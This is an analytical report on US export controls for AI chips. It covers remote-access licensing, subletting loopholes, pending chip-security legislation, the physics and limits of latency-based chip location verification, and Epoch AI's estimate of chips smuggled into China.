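Companies involved in running the chips see different parts of the arrangement, and none of them necessarily sees the whole.

The colocation provider sees electricity use and deliveries but has little to do with the users. But the rule mentions the "operator of the overseas data center", which in ordinary language could mean the colocation provider as well as the cloud company renting space from it. A provider that wants to be safe can require its tenants, by contract, to check their own customers and report the results, though it would still depend on the tenants to tell the truth.

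Cloud operators know much more. They have the customer's name, payments and contract, the number of chips reserved, and the network addresses people log in from. But engineers in Shenzhen can connect through an office in Singapore, or through a virtual private network that makes them appear to be there. Working hours don't help locate them either, because Malaysia, Singapore and China share a time zone. A drop in logins during China's long October holiday would be a better clue, though a Singapore company with many Chinese employees might show one too.

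An operator can often distinguish broad types of work without reading a customer's data. Training a large model tends to keep all the chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions varies with the time of day. These patterns can't confirm that a customer qualifies for the recommender exemption, because recommender systems need training too. To confirm that, the operator would have to examine the customer's programs, which most customers would consider trade secrets.

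A chip maker such as Nvidia knows the first buyer and perhaps the operator. It doesn't have the operator's customer accounts, and the hardware doesn't have to change when one tenant replaces another on the same chips. The chip maker learns something about users who ask it for technical support, but a tenant that wants to stay hidden can send its questions through the operator.

Subletting makes the user harder to identify. Suppose the Malaysian operator rents its 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company that sells computing time, which rents them to the Shenzhen group's subsidiary. The operator's records show only the Singapore company as a customer. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the second rental doesn't make the arrangement lawful, but only the Singapore company has the record that would prove the subsidiary has access. If the Singapore company splits its order between two unconnected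 operators, each has a customer renting 500 chips, and no single data centre exceeds the threshold.

A contractor can hide the user without renting out any chips. Its own engineers could train a model in Johor to the Shenzhen company's instructions and send the company the finished model, so every login would come from the contractor. The rule refers to computing provided "to or for" a company, so this seems to need a licence too, but an investigator would have to find the contract or follow the payments to detect it. Operators could require every tenant to name its customers and keep the contracts for inspection. They would also have to make tenants pass the same terms on to their customers, and so on at every further layer, as the seller of a server must do to keep a right of inspection after a resale.

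### Costs, countries and enforcement

The new licences give BIS much more information to review. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not shown how much more diversion the licences would prevent than better enforcement of the old rules would. With so few officers in Asia, BIS can verify only a small share of what applicants tell it.

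Even unverified applications have some use, because they identify the buyer before the goods leave and a false one can become evidence, like the buyers' statements to suppliers in the Singapore case. But another form is unlikely to stop anyone willing to label H200s as "adapters". The rule will probably have the most effect on companies like Indosat, which did business openly under the old law and have a reputation to protect.

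Those companies also face delays. On 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to Indonesia and three other Southeast Asian countries. *Nvidia Setop Pengiriman Server ke Indonesia dan 3 Negara ASEAN Lain* (Berlian, 2026) reported the same request. A buyer with no Chinese customers must wait too, and may be paying for an empty data hall in the meantime.

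BIS chose the five countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but Bureaucracy Times notes that the agency did not publish evidence for each one. The prosecutions readily support including Malaysia and Singapore. Megaspeed has a subsidiary in Indonesia, and Thailand appears in the Tampa charges. Brazil is harder to explain because it has played no part in the main cases.

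The shipments that C4ADS found in customs records went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is on the list for the new licences, so smugglers could send more through the other two. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting other officials, but this takes time, and a shipment could get through first. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. Moving legal rentals to an unlisted country does not avoid the rule, because the requirement based on the user applies everywhere.

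EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS gave no figure for the computing at issue, so it will be hard to judge later whether the rule reduced it. Companies had no chance to dispute the threshold before it took effect. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual origin for an export rule. The Commerce Department was then under heavy criticism over smuggling, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes it as scrambling to show it was acting. That may explain the haste, but BIS had left remote access open since 2009, and the INF Tech case had been public for a year.

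Singapore's ministries were reviewing the rule, discussing its scope with US authorities and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses "trusted access" to chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its export permits, which do not cover remote access. It also announced that it was checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had left the country legally.

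Companies in both countries have tried to do business with both American suppliers and Chinese customers. Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said this would become "progressively harder" until they had to choose. The rule doesn't yet require that choice. A Malaysian operator can still serve Chinese tenants below the threshold, or apply for a licence to serve larger ones. If BIS approves very few applications, companies will in practice be much closer to having to choose.

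### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's rules, so that BIS could control access to a chip over a network as it controls the chip's export. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. That bill would lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

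Johnson reports that BIS issued the November rule under the 2018 act. The rule still mainly controls the hardware, requiring a licence when somebody exports a chip, passes it on or changes its use. That requirement is hard to apply to a data centre that lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, because the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. That may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports. The threat matters less to an operator that plans to run its old machines until they fail than to one that still wants Nvidia's next chips. If BIS had explicit power over remote access, it could require a licence for the rental itself and penalise an operator that continued without one.

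## Location checks built into the chip

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips sold abroad to come with a reliable way of telling whether they have gone to China or another arms-embargoed country. One accepted method is location verification, which uses technical evidence from the chip itself to show where it is. Nvidia already has software that can estimate which country a chip is in, though its customers decide whether to install it. In both cases, the evidence is how long the chip takes to answer a message.

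### From reply time to distance

The check is an exchange between the chip and a landmark server, a computer whose location and operator the verifier trusts.

1. The server generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it alone holds, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.
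4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time, and no other machine can sign it without the key. Advanced AI chips already contain such keys, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain. The conversion in the last step is simple, because the message has to travel to the chip and back:

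distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 100 km of distance. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore in less than about 20 ms, the chip is therefore not in China.

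| Reply time at a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 14 ms | 1,400 km | No |
| 24 ms | 2,400 km | Yes, in the far south |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes, as far north as Shanghai |

The 40 ms reply does not by itself show that the chip is in Shanghai, because a chip in Singapore with a slow connection could take just as long to reply. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the check can prove that a chip is close but not that it is far away.

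Suppose the chip is in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore. Several ordinary delays add to the reply time:

| Source of delay | Time |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, there and back | 9 ms |
| Cable route 200 km longer than the straight line | 2 ms |
| Network equipment along the way | 2 ms |
| Signing | 1 ms |
| Total | 14 ms |

The limit is 1,400 km instead of 900 km, which is still short of China. If congestion adds another 10 ms, the limit grows to 2,400 km and the check no longer excludes Hainan. The verifier can deal with congestion by repeating the exchange many times and keeping the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough.

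Repeating the measurement doesn't remove the delay caused by slow signing. If a chip always took 50 ms to sign, that would add 5,000 km to the upper limit on its distance. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it knew that nobody could make the chip sign faster. Signals also travel about 50% faster through air than through ordinary fibre. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond, and would need a reply from Singapore within about 13 ms to rule out Hainan.

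### Several servers

A reply to one server places the chip within a circle around that server, and replies to two servers place it where their circles overlap. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 310 km apart. If a chip answers servers in both cities within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of each. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, but the overlap covers only about 16,000. Most of the overlap is in southern Malaysia and the Strait of Malacca, but it also touches the coast of Sumatra, so these two servers could not rule out Indonesia. A third server in another direction might rule it out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives methods for finding the most likely point from several distance estimates, but describes network checks as insufficient on their own.

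The precision a verifier needs depends on the site. A location estimate for a chip in Johor could be off by 1,000 km and still show that the chip is well outside China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server in the city within 2 ms could still be in China.

A verifier could also check that a chip is still at its registered data centre by setting a maximum reply time for that site. Reply times vary even when a chip hasn't moved, so the maximum has to be well above the fastest reply, or the check will keep rejecting chips that are still in place. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) points out that each millisecond of slack allows for about 100 km of extra fibre, so a chip could be moved that much farther away without failing the check.

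A passed check shows that a particular chip is in a particular area at that moment. It doesn't identify the chip's owner or its user, who may be in another country, as INF Tech was. It also doesn't show where the chip will be next month, but if the server checks every day, an owner who ships the chip away has at most a day before it stops responding.

### Tests of the method

There is little public evidence from real networks. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary version for the H100, but they give no error figures.

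*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud machine. The researchers timed its connections to measuring points around the world, of which 169 responded. They checked whether the times fit the machine's true location and 11 other data-centre locations. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the other 11.

That is a good result for an inexpensive method, but of limited use for export control. The test failed to rule out two wrong locations, which matters little if they were near the true one but a great deal if they were across a restricted border. It also timed the machine as a whole, not a signature from inside its graphics chip, and nobody was trying to deceive it. The operator of one measuring point had registered the wrong location for it, so it appeared to receive a reply from far away in less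 than a millisecond, which is physically impossible. The researchers discarded it because it disagreed with the others, but a verifier that relied on only two or three servers might not have noticed the error.

Rajaraman and colleagues tested a more elaborate design in simulation. It puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each approved site, so the signal avoids the owner's computers and most of the variation in ordinary networks. In the simulation, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the maximum was 2.6 ms, equal to about 260 km. The system rejected every reply that came through an extra 300 km of fibre. With ordinary 5G, the extra fibre had to be 2,000 km long for every reply to be rejected. The simulated cell contained one device and no other traffic, but a real one might have to serve thousands of chips.

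They also calculated how to avoid false alarms. Their limit wrongly rejects about one honest reply in 1,000, so a single failure means little. The verifier would flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine. On a real network, failures often wouldn't be independent, because a damaged cable can delay every reply for days. A verifier would need to check whether replies from other chips at the same site had slowed too.

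### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Data-centre chips don't have the satellite receivers that phones use to find their position to within a few metres, and the signals are too weak to reach most server halls. Each site would therefore need an outdoor antenna and a cable to the machines. The verifier would also have to trust the position reported by the owner's equipment.

An internet address is easier to obtain, since every connected machine uses one. Commercial databases match addresses to countries, largely using records that network companies have registered. But the address shows where a connection joins the public internet, and an owner can send traffic through another country with ordinary office software.

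| Method | Usual precision | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Metres, under open sky | The receiver, and whoever reports its position |
| Internet address | Country, sometimes city | The database and the owner's network |
| Reply delay | Tens to thousands of kilometres | The chip's key and the landmark servers |

Reply delay is the least precise of the three, but it is the only one with a physical limit that the owner can't change. An internet address can still serve as a cross-check. If a chip's address is in Malaysia but its replies to a server in Singapore never take less than 40 ms, someone should investigate the mismatch.

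### Nvidia's software

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that uses this method. According to PC Gamer, the software roughly estimates a chip's location by timing communication with Nvidia's servers. It also uses the chip's confidential computing functions, which protect data and let the chip prove its identity. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* confirms that the software does not use satellite positioning.

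Nvidia described the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the health, integrity and inventory of a company's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had at that point demonstrated the location function only in private and had not formally confirmed it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports instead that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia has been expanding the tool since the Megaspeed affair.

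The data-centre operator chooses whether to install the software, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can also disable or remove it. The operator sees the results, and Nvidia presumably can too because its servers do the timing. Nvidia's description mentions no automatic report to BIS.

A smuggler would not install the location-check software, but if Nvidia made it a condition of sale, it could identify the chips that never responded. If this condition had covered every chip Megaspeed bought, Nvidia would have had the serial numbers of those that weren't responding, and could have asked Megaspeed to show it those chips before selling the company any more.

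### How the bill loosened

Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton's version gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the effort in the House. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved their bill on 26 March 2026, clearing it for a vote of the full House. The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

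Successive texts demanded less:

| Version | Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification |
| House, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" |
| House committee, March 2026 | One year | A way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same, as far as the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations support it |

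The June version is U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill. It accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another party the Secretary considers reliable;
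- location verification by reply time, through software or firmware (the basic software stored in a device);
- anything else that gives the Secretary significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so an exporter might never have to locate a chip by reply time. The Commerce Department could instead accept audits like Super Micro's at Company-1. Rehman (2026), a critic who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is strong after the Company-1 case. The text allows the department to insist on surprise visits but does not require it to.

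A provision that has attracted less attention may be the most useful. It allows, but does not require, the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip, and to make anyone in the supply chain supply that information. The record would be close to a shared register of serial numbers, and would provide a list of chips to look for in a location check.

The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States or to products not designed or marketed for data centres. The Secretary could waive its requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and several other conditions were met, but would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

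The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more staff to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people might be enough if software did most of the checking, but not if BIS had to audit sites across Asia itself.

The Act came much closer to becoming law in December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican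 released the bill's text on 8 December, that the House could vote that week, and that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that some of the defence bill's language comes from the Chip Security Act, though negotiators may have changed the June wording. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

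### Chips that do not answer

The method can work on some chips already in use, since the H100 prototype relied on functions the chip already had. Owners would still have to install new firmware. A smuggler would refuse, or might install it to pass one check and then restore the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against such a rollback is probably too weak, and suggests that new chips could be necessary.

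The Act would also be slow to cover old chips, because its requirement applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that a Malaysian cloud operator bought in 2024 would not need a security mechanism until it next changed hands or crossed a border. The June text separately allows the Secretary to verify the location of chips that have already left the United States, but an owner in China has little reason to cooperate.

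Offline machines can't respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check starts working only after somebody has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A tracker hidden in the shipment is more useful at those stages. Some honest operators, including military ones, keep their machines off the internet permanently, and a diverted cluster can also train a model without an internet connection.

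A missing answer is therefore a reason to make inquiries, not evidence of smuggling. The June text allows for this. If a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, the Commerce Department can require a report after a reasonable time for repairs.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that works offline. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip in Shenzhen would be hard to deliver to Kuala Lumpur in time, particularly if the owner had to use an established courier. Data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or roughly five chips. Removing a chip would be more disruptive in newer machines, because the owner of a rack like the one in Shanghai would probably have to send a whole tray with four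 chips. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

For chips that do answer, the location check is reliable only if the key stays secret. If someone extracts the key, another machine can sign in the chip's place, and the server will measure the distance to that machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would make the result much more trustworthy than it is with existing chips. But the June text does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the hardware for location verification, so manufacturers would decide whether to add this protection.

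The check also depends on trusting the landmark servers. Someone who controls a server can falsify its measurements, and someone who controls the network path to it can distort them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips and their approved sites, and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. They acknowledge that people could still evade the check, but argue that it would be worthwhile if it made smuggling more expensive. They also suggest using the check to decide where to send inspectors. This seems to be its best use, because a list of chips that have stopped responding would guide BIS's few officers better than the buyer's paperwork.

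### Supporters and opponents

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The campaign group FDD Action also urged members of Congress to vote for the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026). The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggests that better detection of smuggling could also benefit the industry by allowing more flexible controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries.

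Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of firms that track sensitive shipments has endorsed the bill. The Russian state agency Sputnik, summarizing the same report in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), names them as GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. In their letter, the firms predict higher chip sales and faster export approvals, and acknowledge that they would benefit because they develop location technology.

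The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has opposed the bill, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

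Nvidia's own software is good evidence that location checks are feasible, at least for estimating which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. But nobody has shown that the method works on a large scale against owners who don't want to be found.

Cost is a weak objection to the reply-time method. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business, at its latest quarterly rate, takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. Audits and extra paperwork would probably cost the industry more than the reply-time method.

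The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in it, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a location check needs only a signature on a random number and doesn't have to read anything the customer is computing. But the check does add software that handles a secret key and accepts messages from outside, and attackers could exploit a mistake in that software. Independent researchers should be able to examine the code before thousands of data centres install it.

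Privacy is easier to protect. An estimate accurate only to a few hundred kilometres reveals little about a cloud operator that already advertises its data centre in Johor, but if the landmark server is very close, the estimate can be precise enough to identify a building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests having the chip time the server's replies instead, potentially without identifying itself to the server, and report only that it is in a permitted area. The verifier would then have to trust the chip to calculate correctly as well as to keep its key secret.

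Nvidia's main problem is what foreign customers will believe. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the company treats worries about tracking and about backdoors as the same problem, because both could drive customers to its competitors. Transformer points out that neither the Act nor a reply-time check needs a backdoor. That may not reassure a buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia if the check comes from an American company under an American law.

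Chinese officials have already used such fears against Nvidia. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chips, saying that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's products (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Remote shutdown would threaten the owner of a chip lawfully sold to China much more than a location check, which would only confirm that the chip is in China. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a "kill switch" or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It doesn't forbid one either, so the Commerce Department could still try to require one under its other powers.

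## Estimating how many chips were never traced

Location checks might one day show which chips have stopped responding. No such list exists for the chips already smuggled, so researchers estimate their number from known cases. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the upper limit, they would make up more than half of China's.

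Epoch estimates the total in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so an analyst can count either diversions outside China or sales inside it, and the two totals should roughly agree. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, producing a spread of results.

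### Adding up alleged diversions

The diversion route starts from a list of twelve cases from indictments and press investigations.

| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sold to Company-1 | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three large dealers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
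| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor and two small sellers | 466 | 147 |
| Epoch AI's total (rows are rounded) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power on the list, and the other ten cases come to about 30,000 H100-equivalents. No court has found that the chips in either of the two big cases reached China. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of Company-1's servers in the Super Micro case, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also reduces the total for the whole list by about 20 per cent to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

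The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A simplified version shows how much the detection rate matters. The figures below are an illustration, not Epoch's own. They take the middle of Epoch's range for each of the two big cases, add the other ten, and keep 80 per cent:

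(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

| Detection rate | 153,000 divided by the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

These results cover almost the same range as Epoch's simulation, so most of the uncertainty comes from this one number. Epoch acknowledges that it cannot confidently choose between the two ends based on the evidence.

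The division also makes the estimate very sensitive to the two big cases. At a rate of 25 per cent, every known chip stands for three unknown ones:

| What reached China | Adjusted total | Divided by 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips in both big cases | 226,000 | 902,000 |
| The middle of Epoch's ranges | 153,000 | 612,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips | 109,000 | 435,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's, and only $510 million worth of Company-1's | 47,000 | 189,000 |

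If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, this method would cut the estimate by about 177,000 H100-equivalents. About 133,000 of those would be chips from other schemes, even though nobody had learned anything new about those schemes. An analyst could avoid this by raising the detection rate at the same time, but would have to guess by how much.

Epoch writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The diversion route alone supports that claim less strongly. If its results follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), the published range implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

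### Where the 25 per cent comes from

The article gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, in the main text, but as 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5, in a note. The simulation probably used the range in the note, because the median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two limits, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but 28 for 10 and 80. Lowering the upper limit from 80 to 60 per cent raises the lowest total in the simplified calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

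Epoch based the rate partly on detection rates for other offences, which were 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use records to find earlier shipments. The Super Micro and Singapore cases are examples, since prosecutors in both alleged more than a year of past sales. In drug cases, investigators can learn little about earlier parcels from the one they seize.

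The comparison is weaker in other ways. A tax office can audit people chosen at random to learn how much its ordinary methods miss, but nobody has checked a random sample of exported AI chips. A tax office can also demand records from everyone it taxes, while a chip's trail runs through several countries and ends in one where the trade is legal and BIS can hardly investigate. This suggests a rate below 25 per cent. Smugglers also prepare for checks. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

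A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers, however, attracts attention from auditors, landlords and reporters, while someone selling 50 chips a month may never be noticed. The share of smuggling that becomes public is therefore probably higher for large schemes than for small ones. If 60 per cent of the smuggling in large schemes is public but only 5 per cent of the rest, the two big cases imply 215,000 H100-equivalents and the ten others 480,000, or 695,000 in all. With 10 per cent for the smaller schemes, the total falls to 455,000. On either assumption, small smugglers handle most of the chips, and reporters should be able to find many of them selling in China.

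### Counting sellers inside China

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and verified 25, many of which sold dozens of chips a month. A month later The New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11, one of which described an order for 2,000. Allen reports that The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that year, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, eight deals of $100 million would come to about 16,000 H100s.

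The Financial Times examined sales contracts, photographs and advertisements, and in July 2025 estimated that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of that investigation, describes social media groups that matched hundreds of traders with data-centre suppliers. One distributor said there was no shortage. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for $400 million.

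Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several sellers can advertise the same stock.

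Epoch estimates a yearly total from such surveys by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, a method it takes from Grunewald and Fist. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find, which raises the total to about 143,000. This calculation is simplified, since in the full simulation a few very large sellers push the average up.

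The volume per seller is the least certain number in this estimate. In the press reports Grunewald and Fist collected, the average was about 200 chips a year, and 75 sellers of that size would move only 15,000. They set the range much higher because single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips show that some sellers are far bigger. That is reasonable, but a handful of large dealers then account for most of the estimated total, and they are known mostly from what they told journalists, which they had a reason to exaggerate if they were looking for customers.

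Adding up sellers' sales can also count chips twice, because traders sell to one another. According to Chinese financing filings described in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, which rents them to the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, a survey that added up both traders' sales would have counted each server twice. A survey of advertisements would probably have missed both companies.

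For 2025, Epoch uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reporters counted them that year. It also allows for a seller moving up to 40,000 chips a year while the H20 restrictions were in force, roughly the rate at which Gate of the Era was reportedly selling. For both years together, the median estimate for the resale route is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

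### Why the combined median is 660,000

Epoch combines the routes by repeatedly drawing a result from each simulation and taking a weighted average of the two. It gives diversions more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than the weighted average of the separate medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which would be a little under 615,000.

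This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high results. Suppose each route can give only 200,000, 600,000 or 1.6 million, all equally likely, so the median is 600,000. The nine possible pairs have averages, in thousands, of 200, 400, 400, 600, 900, 900, 1,100, 1,100 and 1,600, so the median of the averages is 900,000. A very high result raises an average much more than a low one lowers it. The range also narrows, because both routes give their highest value in only one pair out of nine.

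Epoch points out both effects. Independent draws from two lognormal distributions with Epoch's published medians and ranges, weighted 60 to 40, give a median of about 660,000 and a range of about 290,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch's simulation therefore probably works in much the same way.

Drawing independently from the two routes makes sense only if their errors are unrelated. If both were always wrong in the same direction, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly related. Five of the twelve diversion cases, including all three large dealers, are also evidence for the resale route. The Financial Times saw Super Micro products on sale in China, and nobody knows how many of them came from Company-1. Epoch averages the routes rather than adding them, so these overlaps don't count any chip twice. But a dealer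 who exaggerated to a reporter would have raised both totals, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The published range is probably somewhat too narrow.

### Three estimates compared

Grunewald and Fist's paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) covers only 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds an estimate for 2025. Epoch dates the ChinaTalk article to April 2025, but that must be a mistake, because the article takes into account the Super Micro charges of March 2026.

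| Median (90 per cent range), thousands | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
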